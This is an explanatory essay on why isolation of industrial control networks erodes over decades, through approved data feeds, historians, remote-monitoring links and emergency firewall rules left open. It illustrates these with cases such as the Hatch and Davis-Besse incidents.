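# Why network isolation decays over a facility's operating life

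## What network isolation means and what counts as losing it

Network isolation is the separation of a protected group of computers from outside networks, so that data enters or leaves only by routes the designers chose. Power stations, factories, water works and some computing centres rely on it to keep intruders away from equipment that can injure people or stop a service. Isolation tends to weaken over a working life of several decades, as people add connections to a network that began with none, sometimes without approval or a drawing to record them. Isolation decays when a network gradually gains paths that the design did not allow, or when the paths it did allow gradually widen.

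Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and cooling plant. Information technology (IT) means an organisation's ordinary business computers and networks, which usually connect to the internet. Most problems arise at the boundary between OT and IT, but a control network can also gain its own outside connection, such as a modem or a supplier's line, that bypasses the business network.

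### The networks in a plant

At a waterworks, a sensor measures the level in a tank and sends the reading to a controller, a small hardened computer. The controller compares the reading with the set point, the level the operators want, and sends a command to a pump or valve. The level changes, and the sensor sends a new reading. This loop repeats every few milliseconds in some processes and every few minutes in others, and it needs nothing from outside the site.

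One step up, in the control room, operators watch the process on screens and change set points, engineers load new programs into the controllers from a workstation, and a server collects readings. The control network links all of these machines. Many control networks also extend well beyond the facility's fence by design. Where equipment is scattered over a district, as with pumping stations and pipelines, the control centre reaches it by radio, telephone line, cable or satellite and polls each site at a fixed interval, for example every 5 or 60 seconds. According to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards agency, field sites often have a separate modem or long-distance link as well, so that staff can diagnose faults without travelling.

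The business network, which handles e-mail, accounts and maintenance planning, lies beyond the control network, and the internet lies beyond that. Engineers often number these layers using the Purdue model, a reference scheme from the 1980s. Sensors and valves are at level 0, controllers and control-room machines at levels 1 and 2, site-wide operations at level 3, and business systems at levels 4 and 5. NIST advises allowing messages only between neighbouring levels, so that an office computer at level 4 cannot contact a controller at level 1 directly.

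A firewall enforces such a rule. It sits between two networks, checks traffic against a list of which computers may contact which others and with what kinds of message, and drops whatever the list does not permit. Designers often add an intermediate zone, or demilitarized zone (DMZ), between the business and control networks. This small network has firewall rules on both boundaries and holds only the servers both sides need. For example, the control network can send a copy of yesterday's output figures to a server in the zone, and a manager's computer can retrieve them from there, so no message travels from the office to the plant. An intruder who captures the server must still get past a firewall to reach the control network. For this reason, *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its partner agencies,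 describes the zone as a buffer.

### Air gap, segmentation and one-way gateway

An air gap is the absence of any network link, wired or wireless, between a system and outside networks. The usual reference, *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), requires that the two systems have no physical connection and that data crosses only by hand, under human control. Shirey's example is a person who carries a disk across a room from one computer to another. Everything on the disk crosses the gap, including anything the carrier does not know about. Shirey's wording leaves some doubt about whether a radio link counts as a physical connection. When a working group of certificate issuers and browser makers discussed the definition in 2022, one proposal, quoted in *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022), was to add the words "or wirelessly".

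Segmentation separates networks that remain physically linked. For example, a firewall rule might let a maintenance-planning computer in the office request each pump's running hours from one server in the intermediate zone. The rule lets the request in and the answer out, but it also lets in anything an intruder can disguise as such a request. Only configuration separates the two sides, and a person with the right password can change it in a minute.

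A one-way gateway, or data diode, is a device whose hardware lets data pass in only one direction, commonly because one side has a light source and the other has only a detector. A plant can use one to send telemetry (measurements that equipment transmits automatically) to a distant monitoring centre without letting any command or reply back in. Because the hardware sets the direction, a mistake in the settings cannot reverse it. NCSC cautions that a diode does not check the content of the data. The agency also advises against installing two diodes in opposite directions and joining them with software into a two-way exchange, which would pass a quick inspection for diodes but lose most of their benefit.

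### A property of all paths over time

A protected network is isolated when no path, permanent or occasional, carries data between it and outside networks except the paths its design allows. An air gap is neither necessary nor sufficient for isolation. A plant whose only path to outside networks is an outbound data diode included in its design is isolated but has no air gap.

Let D be the set of paths the design allows, where a path is defined by its two ends, its direction and the kinds of traffic it can carry. Let P(t) be the set of paths open at time t. The network is isolated over a period if every path in P(t) belongs to D throughout that period. An inspection at time s tests only P(s), so passing it does not show that the network was isolated over the whole period.

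If a technician's laptop is connected to the control network by cable and to the business network by wireless at the same time for 2 hours each month, it joins the two networks for 480 hours over 20 years. A month has about 730 hours, so an inspector who arrives at a random moment has a 2/730, or about 0.3%, chance of finding the connection. One random inspection a year for those 20 years would have only about a 5% chance of finding it at least once, and it would take 253 inspections to reach an even chance.

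Real inspections are not random, which can raise or lower the chance of finding the laptop connected. If the inspector and the technician both keep office hours, perhaps 160 a month, the chance per visit rises to a little over 1%. If the inspector announces the visit, it probably falls to zero, because the technician leaves the laptop unplugged that day. Records work much better than visits. A log of every device that joined the control network over the past month would include the laptop, though it would not show the wireless link on the laptop's other side. NCSC recommends continuously monitoring data flows within and between network segments, partly to check that the documented separation is in force.

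If isolation is defined by what the design allows, an owner can approve an existing connection, redraw the diagram and call the network isolated again. The definition therefore also has to consider whether approval came before the connection. NCSC wants a written business case before any design work on a connection begins, covering what the link is for, what risk is acceptable, what a compromise could do and which senior person is accountable. A link that has gone through such a process changes the design, but one that somebody finds and then adds to the diagram still counts as decay.

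Emergency planners use "isolation" differently. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency uses it to mean an operator's ability to disconnect from business and third-party networks, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*. The Australian Signals Directorate's *New guidance to help fortify Australia's critical infrastructure* sets a similar goal of running vital OT apart from other networks for 3 months while keeping the service going. A plant could have that ability and still stay connected in normal operation. Under both meanings, operators need to know what connections they have, because they can only cut the ones somebody has listed. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026) accordingly tells operators to map and record their connections to vital systems. Some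 of these connections are easy to overlook. *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* (2026), from WaterISAC, the US water sector's security information centre, warns about control systems that depend on the business network for logins, clock time or backups. A control room that relies on that network for logins may lose them when it disconnects.

### Four histories behind one complaint

When people say that a plant "is not really isolated any more", they may be describing any of four different histories, and the difference matters for explaining or preventing the loss.

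In the simplest case, a facility starts out isolated and later loses that isolation. For example, the builders leave no link to the outside, an inspector confirms this, and in year 12 a contractor installs a modem to avoid a long drive. Because the facility was once isolated, it makes sense to ask how quickly the isolation decayed and why.

In other plants the isolation existed only in the drawings, perhaps because the installer left a support line in place or because a piece of equipment arrived with a radio that the buyer had not asked about. NCSC warns that hidden devices in a supplier's product can alter the connections an operator believes it has, and that a radio link missing from the network diagram is still part of the network's edge. Inspectors in year 15 cannot tell such a plant from one that lost its isolation, unless somebody kept trustworthy records from the first year. That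 weakens the survey evidence on this subject, including the average of 11 direct connections between business and control networks that a former US official reported and the controls engineer Eric Byres quoted in a column in Communications of the ACM. That figure counts the links present on the day of assessment and doesn't show when each one was added.

In a third history, management approves a firewall and a link to head office for good reasons, but ten years later staff still call the control system "air-gapped". This is likely to happen with safety systems, which bring a process to a safe state when readings cross a threshold. Designers historically kept them air-gapped even from the rest of the control system, but as NIST describes, some modern products exchange data with it. An owner who buys one has deliberately given up the gap. Vendors add to the confusion by using the term broadly.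 IBM's *What is an air gap?* lists "logical" and "cloud" air gaps beside the physical kind, though it acknowledges that they offer less robust security. The outdated name is harmful because someone who believes that a network has no outside link has little reason to monitor it or change its default passwords. Byres quotes a fellow security specialist's view that no vulnerability is as great a risk as the belief that a system is isolated.

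Finally, an allowed path can widen. Suppose the design lets one engineer at a supplier reach one controller through a virtual private network, an encrypted tunnel across somebody else's network. The supplier hires more engineers, so someone changes the rule to admit a range of addresses. Then a second controller needs support, and later the whole group does. Nobody has added a cable, so the list of connections is still correct. NCSC gives an example of the end state, in which a contractor who connects to service designated equipment can reach every other device because the control network has no internal divisions. Counting connections won't detect this change, so the definition of a path has to include what the path can carry.

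### Hard cases

A one-way gateway, or diode, that points outward is an allowed path, and isolation holds as long as it is the only path. A diode that points inward deserves more suspicion, because hostile data can enter through it as easily as useful data. NCSC still sees a use for inward diodes, for example to bring logs into an isolated security-monitoring network. The diode blocks any reply to the sender, so an intruder could plant something but would have no way to steer it.

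A leased private line, which a telephone company rents to one customer, is harder to classify. If it joins two sites of the same control network and appears in the design, it lies inside the protected network and does not break the isolation. But the protected network then includes the far site and every way into it, and NIST gives the example of a remote location where a padlock is almost the only thing between a trespasser and the OT network. The line also runs through the telephone company's equipment, and the company could move it onto shared hardware without anyone at the plant noticing. NCSC rates private fibre as less exposed than the public internet, while WaterISAC draws attention to the 2026 guidance's advice to treat any carrier's link as hostile. These positions are compatible, because a leased line can satisfy the definition while leaving the operator dependent on a company whose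 changes it does not control.

A USB stick shows most clearly how an air gap differs from isolation. By Shirey's definition, a stick that a person carries between networks leaves the air gap intact, like the disk in his example, but it is still a path between them. Isolation holds if the design provides for the stick, with a scanning station and a named person in charge, but fails if an engineer brings one from home, even though the air gap remains. The same goes for a laptop that connects to the office network on Monday and the control network on Wednesday, never to both at once.

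Byres bases his case against air gaps on this traffic. A control system needs corrected programs from consultants, software patches and new recipes from the laboratory. Without a network cable, engineers bring them in on USB sticks and laptops, which are harder to manage than a cable and can carry infections just as easily. He concludes in Communications of the ACM that true air gaps do not exist in industrial control, apart from trivial systems and perhaps some extremely dangerous ones such as reactor controls. His premise is sound, and Stuxnet, a worm that spread by USB stick, supports it. His conclusion depends on using "air gap" to mean complete separation from the outside world. Under Shirey's narrower definition, air gaps can exist and still leak. The argument does establish that if a design makes no provision for incoming data, the people who run the plant will work around its isolation.

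A modem that is switched off carries no traffic, so a snapshot inspection would pass it. Whether it breaks isolation depends on who can switch it on and whether the design records this. NCSC recommends links that are active only when needed, so a modem that an operator switches on for an agreed support call and switches off afterwards is an allowed occasional path. If the design doesn't include the modem, it is a latent path until someone first uses it and an unapproved path from then on. An inspector should list it even while it is latent, because someone can open the path just by switching the modem on, and a diagram wouldn't show the change.

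### Why operating life matters

Careful commissioning is not enough to keep a network isolated, because plants outlast their equipment. NIST puts the lifetime of typical IT components at three to five years and that of deployed control technology at 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer. A plant that runs for 40 years therefore goes through about three or four generations of control equipment and eight to thirteen of business equipment. At each replacement, someone decides again what to connect to what, and that person has often never met the original designers.

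Replacing equipment can also remove a barrier that nobody planned. Early control systems used specialised hardware and proprietary protocols, which made them difficult to connect to an office network. NIST describes how low-cost standard networking has been replacing these. The same connection may now need only an ordinary cable. Some of the isolation of older plants was probably a by-product of incompatibility, so no one was responsible for preserving it when the incompatibility went away.

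Keeping old equipment in service also puts pressure on isolation. According to NCSC, once a manufacturer stops supporting a product, the operator has to keep the old skills in-house or hire contractors who have them. A contractor in another city will want remote access. Old controllers also make each new path more dangerous. Zahran, Hussaini and Ali-Gombe (2023), in *Security of IT/OT Convergence*, observe that older devices often support neither authentication nor encryption, because their makers assumed a closed system. Such a controller may obey any command that reaches it. Many plants must schedule outages days or weeks ahead, so a link that took ten minutes to add may stay until the next shutdown because no one will risk removing it sooner.

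Owners and suppliers change over the same decades, which can end isolation even if nobody modifies the network. If a company sells one of two plants that share a private line, that line becomes an outside connection that no design allowed.

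## Planned connections for plant data, reporting and remote monitoring

Managers approve many of the links that join a control network to the outside, in response to reasonable requests. An accounts office may want yesterday's output without telephoning the control room, or a manufacturer may offer to monitor a turbine for early signs of wear. Such a link is part of the design, so it does not break isolation by itself. But it can lead to a break in isolation, because an approved link often carries more than its approvers intended, and each link makes the next one easier to add.

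### How connecting became cheap

IT/OT convergence is the joining of business and control systems through shared networks, software, data and staff. It began when standard networking replaced the proprietary protocols of older control systems. Each protocol belonged to one manufacturer, so an engineer who wanted pump readings on an office computer had to buy that manufacturer's interface and find or write a translation program, then do the same for the next brand. Control systems then adopted office technology, including Windows and TCP/IP, the protocols the internet uses (Kayan, Rana and colleagues, 2021, *Cybersecurity of Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*). Buyers had good reason to want this, because a proprietary protocol tied them to one supplier.

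Suppose a plant has six control systems with six different protocols, and five office programs that each need data from all of them. Linking each system directly to each program takes up to 30 translators. With one common protocol, each system and each program needs a single adaptor, 11 in all. Adding a sixth office program then takes one more adaptor instead of up to six more translators.

The usual common protocol for plant data is OPC, whose current version is OPC UA. For *IT-OT Convergence*, published in 2023 by the control-system manufacturer Emerson, the trade magazine Control Engineering surveyed industrial companies about how they extract data. It found that 59% of respondents used OPC UA, 40% used direct queries and 39% used database access. Respondents could choose several answers, and these three shares add up to 138%, so at least 19% used more than one method. Those respondents'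 plants may have several data paths where a manager pictures one. Emerson warns that the methods other than OPC can disturb a control system and are difficult to secure.

Shared software also means shared flaws, so an attack written for office Windows may work on a control-room computer. Kayan and colleagues nevertheless consider open protocols more secure than proprietary ones because a community keeps them up to date. That is probably right about the protocols themselves, but an improvement helps only the plants that install it, and the same review lists OT as hard to patch and in service for over 20 years.

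### One reading's route from pump to report

Suppose a bearing in a waterworks pump is at 71 °C. An analogue sensor with a range of 0 to 150 °C represents the temperature as an electric current, on a common industrial scale of 4 to 20 milliamps, so 71 °C becomes about 11.6 milliamps. The controller converts the current to a number and holds the latest value in memory. A collector program on a server in the control network copies the number once a second and forwards it to the data historian, a database that stores time-stamped measurements and serves them to other systems. Other software then copies the historian's contents to a second database, the replica, for office staff. At the end of the month, a spreadsheet plots the bearing's temperature from the replica for a maintenance report.

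From the controller onward, each handover usually takes place inside a network session. One computer opens the session by sending a request to a numbered port on another computer, which replies, and the first computer confirms the reply. Data moves only after this exchange, and the receiver acknowledges what arrives so that the sender can resend anything lost. The computer that opens the session is often the one that receives the data.

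| Handover | Who opens the session | What can travel back toward the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor to controller | Nobody: current flows in a wire | Nothing, unless the sensor also has a digital channel for its settings |
| Controller to collector | Usually the collector | Requests for readings, acknowledgements and, in many protocols, commands |
| Collector to historian | Usually the collector | Acknowledgements, login replies, clock corrections, orders to pause or resume |
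| Historian to replica | Either side, depending on the configuration | Acknowledgements, requests for missing data, administrators' sessions, software updates |
| Replica to report | The analyst's computer | Queries, logins and, with some tools, changes to the list of stored measurements |

In Modbus, a widely used control protocol, requests to read a value and requests to change one go to the same port on the controller, and a one-byte code inside the message distinguishes them. A firewall that filters only by port lets both through. The collector's software is written only to read values, but an intruder who takes over its server can send commands to change them through the same firewall opening.

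Even legitimate traffic can do harm if there is too much of it, because a controller can process only so many messages. *Cyber Security at Civil Nuclear Facilities* (Baylon, Brunt and Livingstone, 2015), a study for the policy institute Chatham House, describes a failure at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. In August 2006, with no outsider involved, excess traffic on a plant network apparently caused the controllers of the reactor's recirculation pumps to fail, and staff had to shut the unit down by hand.

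A collector sends readings to the historian and also receives traffic from it. According to GE's *System Components*, a manual page for the company's Historian product, a collector responds to requests to pause or resume collection and can adjust its timestamps to agree with the server's. GE also supplies an agent for managing collectors remotely, because they are often scattered over a wide area. The collector automatically finds the measurements available at its source and presents them to administrators, which is convenient but means that a feed approved for 50 readings can grow to 5,000 without a new cable or firewall rule.

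Office tools can have similar access. GE's Excel add-in retrieves data for reports, and it also lets users add measurements to the historian or edit their parameters. What an analyst can do depends on their account permissions.

Staff who call such a feed "read-only" usually mean that the account is not allowed to change values. A firewall administrator who calls it "outbound-only" means that only the inner computer can open a session. Data can still travel inward in both cases. A firewall that tracks sessions lets replies through automatically, and a reply can contain anything the program at the inner end will accept, including malformed data that exploits a flaw in that program.

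The return traffic is hard to remove because ordinary software depends on it. The sending software needs acknowledgements to confirm that readings arrived, and the two sites need a common clock so that their records agree closely enough to put the events of a breakdown in order. The request a manager approves for "a data feed" rarely lists acknowledgements, clock signals or logins.

### Where the historian sits

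A historian has users on both sides of the boundary. Operators want to see yesterday's trends, and MITRE's *Data Historian* (2023, revised May 2026) notes that engineering and business analysis commonly requires access from the corporate network as well. It also describes lower-level historians feeding a plant-level one, so a single site may have to decide where to place several historians.

The cheapest arrangement puts one historian inside the control network and adds a firewall rule for office users. Operators keep their records if the office link fails, and there is only one server to maintain. But every analyst's computer must then be able to connect to a machine inside the control network. For 40 analysts, the firewall must admit 40 computers, or more likely the whole range of addresses in their building. An intruder who takes over any of those computers can try stolen passwords or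 a software flaw on the historian, and from there may be able to contact the controllers directly.

Alternatively, a plant can keep only the collector inside the control network and put the historian, or a replica, in the zone between the two networks. The collector opens a session outward to the zone, the analysts open sessions inward to it, and the firewall refuses any session from the zone to the control network. Niedermaier (2026) recommends this layout in *Historian Systems*, a set of teaching notes made with AI assistance. The layout also tolerates lost connections, because collectors such as GE's store readings during an outage and forward them afterwards. An intruder who takes over the historian in the zone would still control its end of the collector's session and, with software like GE's, could order the collector to pause. To reach a controller, the intruder would need a flaw in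 the collector or a mistake in the firewall rules.

Such mistakes tend to arise during maintenance. The historian in the zone needs patches, backups, logins and an administrator, and each of these may require another rule. If the administrator also looks after the collector, the easiest way to do both jobs from one desk is to add a rule that allows sessions into the control network, which defeats the purpose of the zone.

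A one-way gateway has no return path to misconfigure, but ordinary historian software cannot run across it because acknowledgements cannot come back. Gateway suppliers solve this with a program on each side. The control-side program connects to the historian as an ordinary client, completes its sessions there and converts the readings into a stream that needs no reply. The office-side program rebuilds the stream into a replica of the historian, which analysts can query. It can detect missing readings from the sequence numbers but cannot request a repeat, so the sender commonly transmits everything with redundancy. Analysts who want another measurement must ask someone on the control side to add it, which is inconvenient but means the feed cannot grow without the control-room staff knowing.

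Emerson, which has a commercial interest because it sells products for this market, proposes a version of this design in which a server outside a data diode holds a copy of the control system's data. Office and cloud applications can use the copy without contacting the control system. Emerson also suggests that OT staff set up and maintain the server, preferably through cloud-based access. The diode still protects the controllers, but the server becomes another machine managed over the internet, and plant staff may come to rely on its charts when making decisions.

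### The Hatch shutdown

On 7 March 2008, Unit 2 of the Hatch nuclear power plant near Baxley, Georgia, shut down automatically after an engineer updated the software on one computer on the plant's business network. Staff used the computer to monitor chemical and diagnostic data from one of the primary control systems. Krebs (2008) described the incident in the Washington Post article *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown*, drawing on a report to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and on the operator's spokeswoman, Carrie Phillips.

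The engineer worked for Southern Company, which managed the plant's technology operations. The update was meant to synchronise data between the office computer and the control system. When the office computer restarted, it reset the data on the control system. The plant's safety systems responded to the missing data as they would to a drop in the water that cools the reactor's fuel rods, and triggered an automatic emergency shutdown that lasted 48 hours.

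Phillips said the emergency systems performed as designed and the malfunction never endangered the plant. She also said technicians already knew that certain computers on the two networks had full two-way communication. They had discovered this while investigating cyber vulnerabilities but had not yet corrected it. The engineer who installed the update did not know that the software synchronised data across the two networks, or that restarting one machine would reset the other. Afterwards, plant engineers physically removed all network connections between the affected servers.

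No attacker took part, and a firewall between the networks might not have prevented the reset, because the synchronising traffic ran between two legitimate computers and a rule allowing them to exchange data would have let it pass. Putting the monitoring computer in an intermediate zone would have helped only if the firewall also blocked writes toward the plant. A one-way gateway would have stopped the reset, because the outer machine could not have sent data to the inner one.

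The link was used for monitoring, which would have made it easy to approve and easy to forget when someone later updated the software. But it allowed data to flow both ways, which was more than monitoring required. The people who had discovered this evidently had not told the person who installed the update, and the repair had not yet been made. Southern Company could have prevented the shutdown by putting a note about the link on the office computer.

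Joe Weiss, a control-systems consultant, told Krebs that replacement power cost about $1 million a day, or roughly $2 million for the two days. Weiss was more concerned that every automatic shutdown makes demands on the safety systems, which always leaves some chance that something goes wrong. Baylon and colleagues add that the water-level reading briefly went to zero, but their account relies on Krebs's article and so does not independently confirm his.

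Weiss said that only a handful of such events had become public, and that Hatch was among them because the NRC documents unusual events at nuclear plants, while other industries need not publish theirs. Weiss therefore expected that similar events had happened elsewhere. That seems likely, but one well-documented case is not enough to estimate how common they are.

Krebs found that the NRC was still finishing its more specific cybersecurity rules. By 2015, according to the US Department of Homeland Security's *Nuclear Reactors, Materials, and Waste Sector Cyberdependencies* (2015), the NRC's example design let data leave the most sensitive levels of a plant but not return to them. The NRC let operators choose how to do this, so they could use a data diode or firewall-like software. All US power reactors, whether running or under construction, had voluntarily gone further and committed to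 "deterministic" isolation of their safety and security systems, the kind that a data diode provides. The rules covered commercial power reactors but not the plants that make their fuel.

### What remote monitoring buys

People who ask for live data generally have a good reason. Suppose the bearing in the waterworks pump warms by half a degree a week. A fixed alarm at 90 °C would sound after 38 weeks, perhaps on a holiday night with no spare bearing in stock. A trend line would show the rise within a month or two, so the waterworks could order the part and replace it during a planned stop. Repairing a machine when its readings indicate wear is called predictive maintenance. It helps staff avoid replacing parts too early on a fixed schedule or too late after a breakdown.

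Comparing readings across a fleet provides information that no single plant has. A pump that vibrates a little more than last year may be wearing out or may just be pumping colder water. A manufacturer with readings from 200 pumps of the same model can tell which is more likely, and if three of them fail in the same way, it can warn the owners of the other 197. To combine the owners' data, the readings have to leave both the control network and the company.

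Remote monitoring has both safety and financial benefits. Weiss's point about automatic shutdowns supports monitoring, since engineers who catch a fault early can fix it before it trips the reactor. Remote readings also spare people journeys to hazardous equipment. On the financial side, Scott Morris, then deputy director for reactor security at the NRC, told Krebs that plants were using more digital technology to put more megawatts on the grid.

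Contracts can make such a link hard to remove. Suppose a manufacturer guarantees that a turbine will be available for 97% of the hours in a year and accepts a penalty if it isn't. The manufacturer will want live readings, both to prevent failures and to check that the owner isn't overloading the machine. If the owner cuts the feed for a month, the manufacturer may argue that the guarantee has lapsed. A control engineer who wants to unplug the cable now needs approval from the purchasing and legal departments, which may know about the link only from the contract. The supplier will often want a login for its own engineers as well.

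Remote monitoring connections have let malware into plants before. In January 2003 the Slammer worm, a program that copied itself between computers running Microsoft's SQL 2000 database software, reached the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. According to Baylon and colleagues, it infected a consultant's network, then the corporate network of the company that ran the plant, and then a control system at the plant. The company had connected that system directly to its corporate network for remote monitoring, without a firewall. The worm's traffic overwhelmed the system, and a display that shows operators the condition of the reactor core was unavailable for almost five hours. The reactor was not running at the time.

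A link meant only for monitoring the plant thus caused operators to lose one of their own monitoring tools. The infection also depended on convergence, because the worm could infect only plant systems that ran the same Microsoft software as the office. Neither the plant nor the office had installed a patch that had been available for six months.

Companies differ over how much cloud access to allow. In Emerson's survey, 50% of respondents would not let a cloud application access the control system directly, while 24% would. Yet 37% planned to move data storage to a public or private cloud, about half of them within two years. A company can refuse direct access and still send the cloud a copy of its data from the historian. The figures date from 2023 and describe intentions, so the share that has since moved may be higher or lower.

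### A weekly file and a continuous feed

Monitoring connections vary widely. In a weekly transfer, for example, a program inside the plant writes the readings to a file, opens a session at 2 a.m. on Sunday, sends the file and closes the session. If this takes ten minutes, the path is open for 10 of the week's 10,080 minutes, and a firewall can block it the rest of the time. GE offers tools for periodic transfers where a steady connection is impossible or too expensive. Such transfers also fit NCSC's advice to keep links active only when needed.

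A continuous feed keeps its session open about a thousand times as long as a ten-minute weekly transfer. That ratio overstates how much safer the weekly transfer is, because an intruder who already controls the receiving server can wait until Sunday, and a program that accepts files can accept a harmful one. But ten minutes a week leaves an intruder very little time to work interactively, trying a command, reading the response and trying another.

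GE's collectors can send readings straight to a cloud service through a web socket, a connection that begins like an ordinary visit to a website and then stays open in both directions. Many firewalls already allow outgoing web traffic, so the new path may need no new rule or approval. GE's diagnostic software also reports a fault when a collector's latest reading is more than an hour late. That is sensible for a continuous feed, but it means that a firewall administrator who closes the port for a weekend causes an error that somebody has to clear, and can expect a call about it.

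Whether a plant needs a live feed depends on how quickly its faults develop. A weekly file is enough if the time from the first sign to the failure is longer than the wait for the next transfer plus the time for a repair. The warming bearing gives 38 weeks of notice, and the transfer and repair take perhaps three. A pump that loses its oil may be ruined in twenty minutes, which is too fast for an analyst in another city to respond, so only an automatic trip at the pump will save it. A live feed to a distant centre is worth having for faults that take from an hour or so to a few days to develop. Many machines have such faults, but many reports that run on live feeds (monthly output, energy use, wear on slow machinery) would be just as useful a week late.

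Large volumes of data favor a continuous feed over periodic file transfers. According to Emerson, a medium-sized control system produces millions of data points a second. At 16 bytes each, one million points a second adds up to nearly 10 terabytes a week, far too much for a ten-minute transfer. Taking 5,000 measurements once a minute produces only about 0.8 gigabytes a week, which is easy to transfer in that time. The choice between a file and a feed therefore depends partly on how much data is collected, and analysts who are not sure what they will need tend to ask for everything.

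### From advice to settings

Analytics is usually advisory at first. For example, an office program might analyze a year of readings and show that the waterworks could save electricity by filling its tank to a lower level at night. An engineer reviews the report and asks the control room to change the set point, so the analysis affects the control network only through a person.

The advice then gets more frequent. If electricity prices change every five minutes, the program can compute a new best level 96 times in an eight-hour shift. That is too many to telephone to the control room, so the engineers display each suggestion on the operator's screen beside a button to accept it. The operator accepts nearly all of them, and after some months the button looks like a waste of attention. Someone proposes that the program write the set point itself, within limits, and that the operator step in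 only when something looks wrong.

The largest change to the network comes when the suggestions first appear on the operator's screen, because data from outside then starts to enter the control network. The largest change in authority comes later, when the operator's consent is no longer required, so a manager who asks only who makes the decision will approve the first change without much scrutiny. By the time anyone considers automatic control, the inward path already exists and the remaining step may be a change of permissions.

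Surveys can also blur the distinction between reading and writing data. Emerson asked in a single question whether a company would let a cloud application access the control system to "pull or write data", so the 24% who agreed may include companies that would never allow writing.

Emerson's proposed server outside the diode can host analytical applications, but their results cannot return to the control system through the diode. An owner who wants to use the results there must have operators type in the settings, move the program inside the control network and find a way to bring in its updates, or build a separate inward path. NCSC's caution against joining two opposite diodes into a two-way exchange applies to the separate path. All three options cost money and need an explicit decision, whereas with a firewall the owner can let the results in by editing one rule.

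Utilities have long operated pumping stations and pipelines from distant control rooms, and Kayan and colleagues observe that Schneider Electric and Rockwell Automation, two large suppliers, patented mobile technologies for such systems nearly 20 years before their review. Analytics changes where the commands come from. A control room belongs to the protected network and has trained staff and its own procedures, while an analytics service may run on rented computers and receive updates on its supplier's schedule.

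If a plant accepts settings from outside, its engineers can limit possible damage by having the controller reject any set point outside a safe range, restrict how fast the set point may move, and return to a local value when the feed stops. The last rule works only if the controller can tell a missing value from a real reading of zero, as the Hatch incident showed. Someone at the plant must also revisit the limits when the pump or tank changes, because the service's supplier will not know about the change.

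## Temporary connections and emergency workarounds that become permanent

A temporary connection is a link or firewall rule that someone opens for a limited purpose and means to close afterwards. Even though everyone involved agreed that it shouldn't last, it can stay open for years, usually without anyone deciding to keep it. It can last as long as a feed from the plant's historian that a manager wanted to keep.

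### Why closing is harder than opening

Suppose a waterworks replaces the controller on a filter, and the supplier's engineer has to load the settings remotely from another city on Tuesday. The project manager asks for the engineer to be given access. The filter can't run without the settings, and by Tuesday afternoon everyone can see whether the access worked.

Suppose a network administrator adds a firewall rule on Tuesday so that a supplier's engineer can set up a filter. By Wednesday the filter works and the project manager no longer needs the rule. The engineer would mildly prefer to keep it, in case the settings need adjusting. The administrator has marked the request as complete because it was only for access, and nobody has asked for the rule to be removed. Forgetting to remove the rule is also harder to notice than mistyping it, because the engineer would phone within minutes if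 the access failed, while a leftover rule doesn't interrupt anyone's work.

Closing a connection can also stop production, and this risk grows with time. Soon after opening the connection, the administrator knows exactly what the rule is for. A year later, a colleague may have set up a monthly report that uses the same opening because it already worked. Whoever finds the rule then can't easily tell what depends on it. Monitoring the rule for a month and counting the connections that use it helps, but a rule that carries traffic only during the annual shutdown will appear unused for most of the year.

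A careful administrator might still leave an old rule in place even when the plant would gain by removing it. Suppose that removing the rule carries a 1 in 50 chance of a stoppage costing $50,000, while keeping it for another year adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a break-in costing $5 million. The expected cost is then $1,000 for removal and $5,000 for each further year of keeping it. But a stoppage would follow within minutes of the change and everyone would know who caused it, whereas a break-in might come years later and investigators might never trace it to that rule.

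Many firewalls can switch a rule off on a set date, so an engineer who still needs access has to ask again. This works only if the person who adds the rule sets the date, which is least likely in an emergency.

### The life of an emergency change

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a software fault stops the controllers of a waterworks' main pumps at 02:10 on a Saturday. The town's tank holds about four hours of water. The supplier's on-call specialist could diagnose the fault remotely, but the approved connection goes through a server that admits only people on a list. The specialist isn't on the list, and the person who maintains the list is asleep.

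The shift manager telephones the plant manager, who agrees to anything that gets the pumps running. The plant manager has the authority to approve this, but neither of them writes the approval down or specifies an address, a type of traffic or an end time.

A technician then adds a firewall rule to let the specialist's computer reach the controllers. The rule doesn't work, because the diagnostic program uses several ports and nobody on the call knows which. After an hour, the technician permits all traffic, and the program connects at once. Testing to find the narrowest rule that works would delay the repair.

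The pumps restart at 04:30. The specialist sensibly asks to keep the access for a few days in case the fault returns. Before going home, the technician accurately records in the shift log that remote support has restored the pumps, but doesn't mention the rule.

On Monday, the plant's procedure requires a change form with a risk assessment and a signature before work starts, but the work is already done. The technician is off until Thursday. The plant manager assumes the network team is handling the form, and the network team doesn't know one is needed. The fault doesn't return, so nobody has a reason to think about the rule again.

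The bypass was reasonable, because a town without water is worse than a weekend of extra exposure. Staff would also ignore a procedure that forbade it. But the rule that allowed the bypass had no expiry date, so it stayed in place after the restart, when the people working on the emergency considered their job done. If several emergencies pass this way without harm, staff may also come to see open rules as normal.

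*The Prevention Bias Problem*, by Dragos, which sells monitoring for industrial networks, describes a rule much like the technician's at an oil and gas facility. While reviewing the design of the site's network, Dragos consultants found a "Permit Any" rule, which lets all traffic through, with "temp" in its name. It had been in force for months and had cancelled the separation the firewall was meant to provide. Dragos adds that such rules had accumulated over time.

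This case is unusually good evidence because whoever wrote the rule recorded in its name that it was temporary. An inspector who finds a broad rule normally can't tell whether it was meant to be permanent. Anyone who read the list of rules could have seen the name, so either nobody read the list for months or those who did were afraid to remove the rule. However, the evidence comes from one unnamed site, described by a company with a product to sell.

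Dragos criticizes security standards for putting too much weight on prevention. By its count, 95% of the controls in NIST's general catalogue, SP 800-53, aim at prevention and only 3% at detection, response or recovery. A yearly check of firewall rules would probably count as prevention, so these figures aren't evidence that standards overlook leftover rules. But an owner who installs a firewall and records it as a working control may never find out that it has stopped working.

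### How leftovers add up

Even careful staff will eventually leave a temporary connection open. If a plant opens 10 a year for 20 years, and staff close each one properly 99% of the time, the chance that they close all 200 is 0.99^200, or about 13%. To have an even chance of closing all 200, they could miss only about one in 289 on average.

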